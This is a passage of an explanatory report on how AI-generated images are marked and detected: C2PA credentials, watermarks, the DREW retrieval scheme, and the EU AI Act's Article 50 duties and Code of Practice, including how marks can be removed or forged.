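|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Matches | Not needed | Not needed | High |
| Credential removed, file otherwise unchanged | Missing | Exact match | Not needed | High |
| Website recompressed the picture | Missing | No exact match | Finds a similar original | Low |
| Watermark copied onto an unrelated photograph | Missing | No exact match | Finds nothing | Low |
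| Credential and watermark removed | Missing | Watermark unreadable | Finds a similar original | Lowest |
| All three methods defeated | Missing | Watermark unreadable | Finds nothing | None |

The figure of 20 out of 60 counts kinds of outcome, not how often they happen, so it does not mean that a third of pictures would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no confirmed origin until C2PA is more common. "High confidence" means only that the file is an exact copy of what the signer signed and that nobody has altered the signer's statements. Whether those statements are true still depends on the signer.

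Microsoft co-founded C2PA in 2021, which matters because the study's test for high confidence is an exact match with a C2PA hash. Watermarks and fingerprints could not have passed this test on their own. It is reasonable for proving that a file is unchanged, but much too strict for judging whether AI made a picture, which is what most viewers want to know. A watermark that is still readable after an image is recompressed can be good evidence that AI made it.

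The difference affects the report's main advice that public checking tools should consider showing only high-confidence results and should clearly distinguish any weaker ones they do show. This would keep many copied watermarks from misleading the public. But it would also hide the result for an authentic picture that a website had recompressed, a case where C2PA's own example has the browser display a warning. The policy lowers spoofing error but raises evasion error. Young and colleagues would let forensic investigators see the weaker signals, and they expect more high-confidence results as platforms start preserving credentials.

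They are cautious because of what they call reversal attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. In one example, an attacker uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records its edit. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports AI involvement, and viewers may dismiss the whole photograph as fake. Meta's "Made with AI" label seems to have had a similar effect without any attacker. Young and colleagues recommend showing the original picture and marking the edited area, so that people can judge whether the change matters.

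An attacker can also do the reverse, stripping an AI image of its marks and signing it as a camera photograph with a certificate stolen from a device. The defence is an up-to-date list of trusted signers, but checking tools can be slow to catch up, as the Nikon case shows. According to the report, conventional offline cameras cannot support high-confidence results unless they have secure hardware for signing, and sophisticated attackers, such as states, are likely to be able to defeat all three methods.

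Young and colleagues see AI-based detectors as a last resort for content that has escaped the other methods. Detectors may be the main defence against images from open-source generators set up to leave no marks. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and cite a study in which off-the-shelf tools fell below 70% precision. In one Microsoft experiment, training a detector on adversarial images cut the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2%. Young's team warns, however, that people trust a better detector more, so the fakes it misses can do more damage.

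### DREW, Saberi's follow-up

*DREW*, a follow-up by Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2024), combines watermarks with a search through a database of originals. The database owner randomly divides the pictures into groups (1,024 in the experiments) and marks each picture with its group's watermark. To trace a copy, the system reads the watermark to find the group, then searches that group for the most similar picture. This is easier than searching the whole database because a group contains fewer lookalikes. If the watermark is too damaged to trust, the system searches the whole database, as it would without a watermark.

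Identifying a group takes fewer bits than identifying a picture, which leaves more room for error correction. Suppose a watermark holds $n$ bits, of which $k$ would be enough for the message, and tampering flips each bit with probability $p$. Reliable reading then requires

$$\frac{k}{n} \leq 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

DREW uses 10 bits of message in a 100-bit watermark, so the message could in principle survive having about 32% of the watermark's bits flipped. Giving each of a billion pictures its own number would take 30 bits and lower the limit to about 19%. These are calculated limits, and real codes of this length do worse. The same trade-off affects C2PA's recovery procedure, because a watermark that must lead to one particular record has less room for error correction than one that only marks a picture as made by AI.

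Saberi and his co-authors report gains in retrieval accuracy of up to 40% for some datasets and edits. In the three collections for which they list full scores, the largest gain is 24 percentage points. In a small art collection, ordinary similarity search found the right original for 75.2% of cropped pictures, and DREW found it for 99.1%. On ImageNet, ordinary search was already less than two points short of perfect accuracy after the same crop, so DREW could add little.

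DREW gained nothing against the noise treatment from the 2023 paper when it used TrustMark, a subtle watermark. The similarity search was much more robust than the watermark. After the heaviest noise tested, it found the right original for 97.2% of ImageNet pictures and 76.5% of the art. StegaStamp survived the noise better than TrustMark but did worse against other edits.

If an attacker removes the watermark, DREW loses only the advantage the watermark gave it. Replacing it with another group's watermark is worse, because DREW then treats the watermark as reliable and searches the wrong group. Saberi and colleagues think attackers would rarely try this, since the model that measures similarity is an easier target.

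DREW also needs a database entry for every original, and it uses no signatures. A match shows only that a picture resembles something in the database, so the user has to trust the database's operator about where the original came from. Ordinary similarity search gets less accurate as a database grows, and the largest collection in the tests had 1.2 million images, far fewer than a major image generator produces.

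### Systems that carry both layers

Adobe runs a service that links watermarks to C2PA manifests. According to Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, software can read the number in a picture's TrustMark watermark and use it to look up the picture's manifest.

OpenAI has attached content credentials to images since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced that it was adding SynthID watermarks. The usual reason for using both, given in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), is that credentials carry more detail, while watermarks are more likely to survive a screenshot. According to OpenAI, however, audio has only the watermark and exported PDFs have only the credential. Its public tool looks for both. A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but it doesn't show how much of the content AI made. A negative result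 doesn't show whether AI was used.

OpenAI presents SynthID as a signal that can outlast the credential, not as a way to recover it. This helps when a website has stripped a picture's credentials. But if someone copied the watermark onto a genuine photograph, the watermark would not lead to a stored record that could expose the mismatch.

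## The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI content

OpenAI chose to put both a signed credential and a watermark on its images. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires marking of some kind, and official guidance usually calls for both methods. The article distinguishes providers, who supply AI systems, from deployers, who use them for more than personal, non-professional purposes.

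### Marking by providers, labelling by deployers

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The mark can be invisible, and it is required on plainly fictional images, such as a drawing of a dragon, as well as on fake photographs of real people.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI content that resembles real people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

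A picture can need a hidden mark but no label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a deepfake on a family's Christmas card. The company behind the generator must mark the picture, but the family does not have to label it.

A platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to preserve marks or help people detect them, though the Commission strongly encourages both. The largest platforms must reduce risks such as disinformation under the EU's Digital Services Act. California's rules for platforms go further than Article 50, which does little about the missing labels that the audits of 2025 and 2026 found.

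### Four tests and two dates

The provider's marks and detectors must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission explains the four tests as follows:

- An effective solution lets people distinguish the provider's AI content from other content.
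- A reliable one does so accurately in normal conditions.
- A robust one still does so after common alterations and adversarial attacks.
- Interoperable solutions work together across companies, whatever marking technique each one uses.

In the Maryland paper's terms, reliability concerns evasion and spoofing errors on unaltered images, and robustness concerns the same errors after tampering. Theorem 1 applies only to robustness.

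Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation gives providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Union (2026) published the same wording in its Official Journal on 24 July, explaining that providers needed four months to adapt without disrupting the market. Nobody has to mark content made before 2 August. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.

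### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act doesn't specify which marks pass the four tests. For that, providers can turn to a voluntary code, which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the finding that in most cases no single marking technique is enough, particularly for content that can spread online. Companies that sign the Code must therefore use two layers:

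1. Signed metadata, which records whether AI generated or manipulated the content and makes tampering evident. C2PA's content credentials fit this description.
2. An imperceptible watermark, which should still be readable when the metadata is gone.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no watermark, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. One layer of marking is also enough for a system inside a closed product, such as a car's navigation, if technical measures keep the output from leaving the product. If that layer is metadata, the robustness requirement doesn't apply.

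Fingerprints and logs of past output are optional, and a company can't rely on them alone. Classifier-based detectors, which the Code calls forensic detection, are optional too. The drafters judged these detectors too immature to meet the four tests. Companies that offer them may restrict the results to verified experts.

The Code also lets a company replace the two layers, even with a single mark, if it can prove to the authorities that the replacement performs at least as well on recognized benchmarks. Until such benchmarks exist, the company can use its own documented tests, which the authorities may review. This fits with Saberi and colleagues' view that a robust watermark is difficult to create but not necessarily impossible.

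### Legal status and signatories

The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have judged the Code adequate. However, following the Code does not legally prove compliance. Under a recital in the amending regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so an authority can still find a signatory in breach.

Signing the Code mainly makes supervision easier. According to the guidelines, authorities will focus on whether signatories have done what the Code requires, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. A company that hasn't signed should compare its own measures with the Code's and explain how they satisfy the law, and it can expect more requests for information.

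On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It listed 219 for the section on labelling by deployers. Only six of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments are on the providers' list. Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Stability AI are not, although Article 50(2) still binds any of them that provides a generator in the EU.

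### Low error rates, but no number

The Code's third and fourth commitments cover performance and testing. None of their measures sets a maximum error rate.

| Test | What a signatory must show | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | People can access and understand the detector's results | None, and the Code states that no metric applies |
| Reliability | "Low error rates" on varied samples, including content without the company's mark | None |
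| Robustness | The same measurements after everyday edits and attacks | None |
| Interoperability | A way for detectors to work together by 2 February 2027 | A deadline, but no performance figure |

The reliability measure covers both missed marks and false alarms, since companies must test how well they detect their own marks and include other content in the samples. But the glossary defines an error rate as the probability that a detector wrongly classifies content as AI-made, which counts false alarms and leaves out missed marks. Under that definition, a detector that hardly ever flags anything could have a very low error rate.

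"Low" is also vague, and even a low rate adds up when a service checks each picture against several companies' detectors, as interoperability invites it to do. If $n$ detectors each have a false-alarm rate $f$ and err independently, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked picture is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

Fifty detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of pictures would together wrongly flag about 4.9%, or 49,000 in a million. A company could avoid most of these false flags by adding a public "signpost", one of the Code's options for interoperability. This second mark, which anyone can read, shows which detector to use, so the service doesn't have to try them all.

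In discussing robustness, Bontcheva and colleagues list everyday changes such as compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, printing and scanning, and adding or removing noise. They also name four kinds of attack: copying, removing or modifying a mark, and regenerating the content. Together, the lists cover the main Maryland attacks, including diffusion purification and spoofing.

The requirements for attacks are looser. Marks should withstand both everyday changes and attacks as far as is feasible, but the detailed rules require companies to ensure robustness only to everyday changes. For attacks, companies only have to ensure that robustness is assessed, and they choose which attacks are plausible enough to test. The Code also suggests judging resistance to attack by whether the detector can identify tampering with a mark. This works if the mark has been copied or altered, but an image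 whose mark has been completely removed may look like any unmarked image.

Companies must test before they release a system and regularly afterwards. For now they use internal benchmarks and industry practice, and outside experts are optional. They must show the authorities their documentation on request, but the Code doesn't oblige them to publish error rates. The 2023 White House commitments didn't require publication either, but now a regulator can demand the results.

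### Whether the law asks for the impossible

A watermark under the Code must be imperceptible to people and remain readable after the content has changed. The trade-off in Theorem 1 concerns low-perturbation marks, but an imperceptible mark can be a high-perturbation one, as TreeRing is. The Code accepts watermarks that a generator adds while making the content, so providers aren't limited to low-perturbation marks.

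Editing tools have less freedom to choose an image that suits the watermark. If a user asks a tool to remove one person from a photograph, the rest should stay as it was, so the tool has to add the mark to a largely fixed image. StegaStamp, the sturdiest mark of this kind in the Maryland tests, also produced the most visible flaws in Google's study. The legal requirements and the trade-off come closest to a real conflict in editing tools.

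If a company's detector missed half its marks after tampering, Saberi and colleagues' Theorem 1 would not fully explain the failure. At the distances they measured, the theorem makes at most a few errors per thousand unavoidable. The company would have to argue that nobody has a better method it could use.

The feasibility clause allows that argument. The guidelines define a feasible solution as one that a provider can implement with currently available technology, so they don't require anything still undeveloped or not yet on the market. They treat feasibility as objective, so a provider can't use its own lack of resources as an excuse, although the cost of a solution can count separately. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Providers must keep up as that practice improves.

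This removes any direct conflict with the mathematics, because the law never requires more than the available technology can do. It also makes the required robustness depend on what the industry has achieved. If every watermark on the market failed against some attack, a company whose watermark also failed might still comply.

Regulators can judge how well a watermark survives everyday edits by comparing it with Google's published figures for SynthID. A provider whose watermark only matched StegaStamp in the same tests would struggle to call it state of the art, particularly now that other companies also use SynthID. Regulators have less to guide them on deliberate attacks, because published work mostly shows that outsiders can remove marks and gives little idea of how much resistance to expect.

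Technical standards could supply a number, but EU-wide standards for marking and detection were still in preparation on 2 December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The EU's AI Office could also endorse benchmarks. The guidelines mention that the Commission could also impose common rules if a code proved inadequate, but the amending regulation's recitals call for removing the Commission's power to adopt implementing acts under that provision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

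### Public detectors and the security of marks

The Code requires a company to offer the public a free detector if the general public may see its AI content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access, with no limit on requests. More than half of the large providers that Indicator and WITNESS examined in August had no such detector, although systems already on the market still had until December to comply.

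An open detector also helps attackers. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can change a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. A forger can use the same method to change an unmarked picture until the detector finds a watermark in it. Google originally restricted SynthID's detector partly for this reason.

The Code encourages limits on how often people can query a detector, and requires good security practice where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. But query limits are hard to reconcile with unlimited access for every journalist and researcher, a group that an attacker could try to join. They also work only when the detector runs on the company's servers. The Commission would ideally like detectors to run on people's own devices, which protects privacy because nobody has to upload a picture. An attacker could query such a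 detector without limit and reverse-engineer it.

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues looked for a mark that anyone can check, that nobody can forge and that survives changes to the image. Signed metadata has the first two properties and learned watermarks can provide the third, but the researchers found no existing scheme with all three. They proved that such a scheme is possible in theory, but concluded that some of its parts cannot be built without a major advance in deep learning.

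The guidelines let providers use their own watermark detectors only until a standard one emerges that is secure, private and able to run locally. If Fairoze and colleagues are right, that could take a long time. Meanwhile, providers will have to choose between a detector that is easy to access and one that is hard to exploit, and the Code gives them little guidance on how to balance the two for images. It lets them withhold a watermark detector from the general public only for plain text, because the results can mislead.

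### Who falls outside the duty

Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but not a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marks. A company that modifies an existing generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider and must mark the output, which in principle closes the gap.

Someone can download an open model and run it at home without the watermarking step. An authority would have trouble finding this person, let alone inspecting the system. The deployer's duty to label deepfakes may not apply either, because the European Commission lists people who make them in a personal capacity and spread them on social media as exempt. Other laws may still apply.

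The four duties in Article 50 also don't include a ban on removing or forging marks. Signatories to the Code must forbid users from tampering with metadata and must not offer tools whose purpose is to defeat marks, but neither rule binds an attacker who uses other software. For open-source systems, a note about good practice in the documentation is enough.

Some exceptions are deliberate and fairly harmless. Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, such as spelling corrections, small crops and noise reduction that doesn't change the meaning. Photographers whose pictures got Meta's "Made with AI" label after light retouching would benefit from such a rule. Source code and some technical output that stays within a company are also exempt, as are unrecorded game scenes if marking them isn't feasible and players know that AI is involved.

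The gaps matter most when people are determined to deceive. Among ordinary users of commercial generators, the law could help a great deal by increasing the number of marked pictures. In the hypothetical example of a million uploads, marking more pictures helped far more than perfecting the detector.

### The critics and the drafters' answer

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that the law lets companies label AI content for machines rather than for people. A company can fully comply with Article 50(2) even if a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Article 50(5) requires that people get clear information no later than their first exposure to the content, but Ball argues that companies meet this requirement only formally, through detectors that most people cannot access.

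The Commission's guidelines partly support this. For marked content, they interpret "first exposure" as the moment someone decides to check a picture and opens a detector. Under this reading, someone who never checks gets no information, and people are least likely to check convincing fakes.

When Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text, experts rejected some critics' claim that watermarks make AI writing worse, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

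The Code responds to doubts about the technology by acknowledging that the best methods are still "an evolving challenge", requiring two layers because one isn't enough, and leaving error limits to benchmarks that don't exist yet. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It is reasonable to leave out a permanent error limit, since one that suited the watermarks of 2026 could soon be too lenient. That reasoning is less convincing for a provisional limit on false alarms, since companies can measure false alarms now and Google already reports them for SynthID.

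On access, the drafters can point to the free public detector and the separate duty to label deepfakes. The Code also requires detectors to show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. It doesn't require a warning that a picture without a mark may still be AI-made, though it encourages companies to teach people how to interpret the results. Building detectors into the platforms where people see the pictures would answer much of Ball's objection, but the Code only encourages this and doesn't require it.
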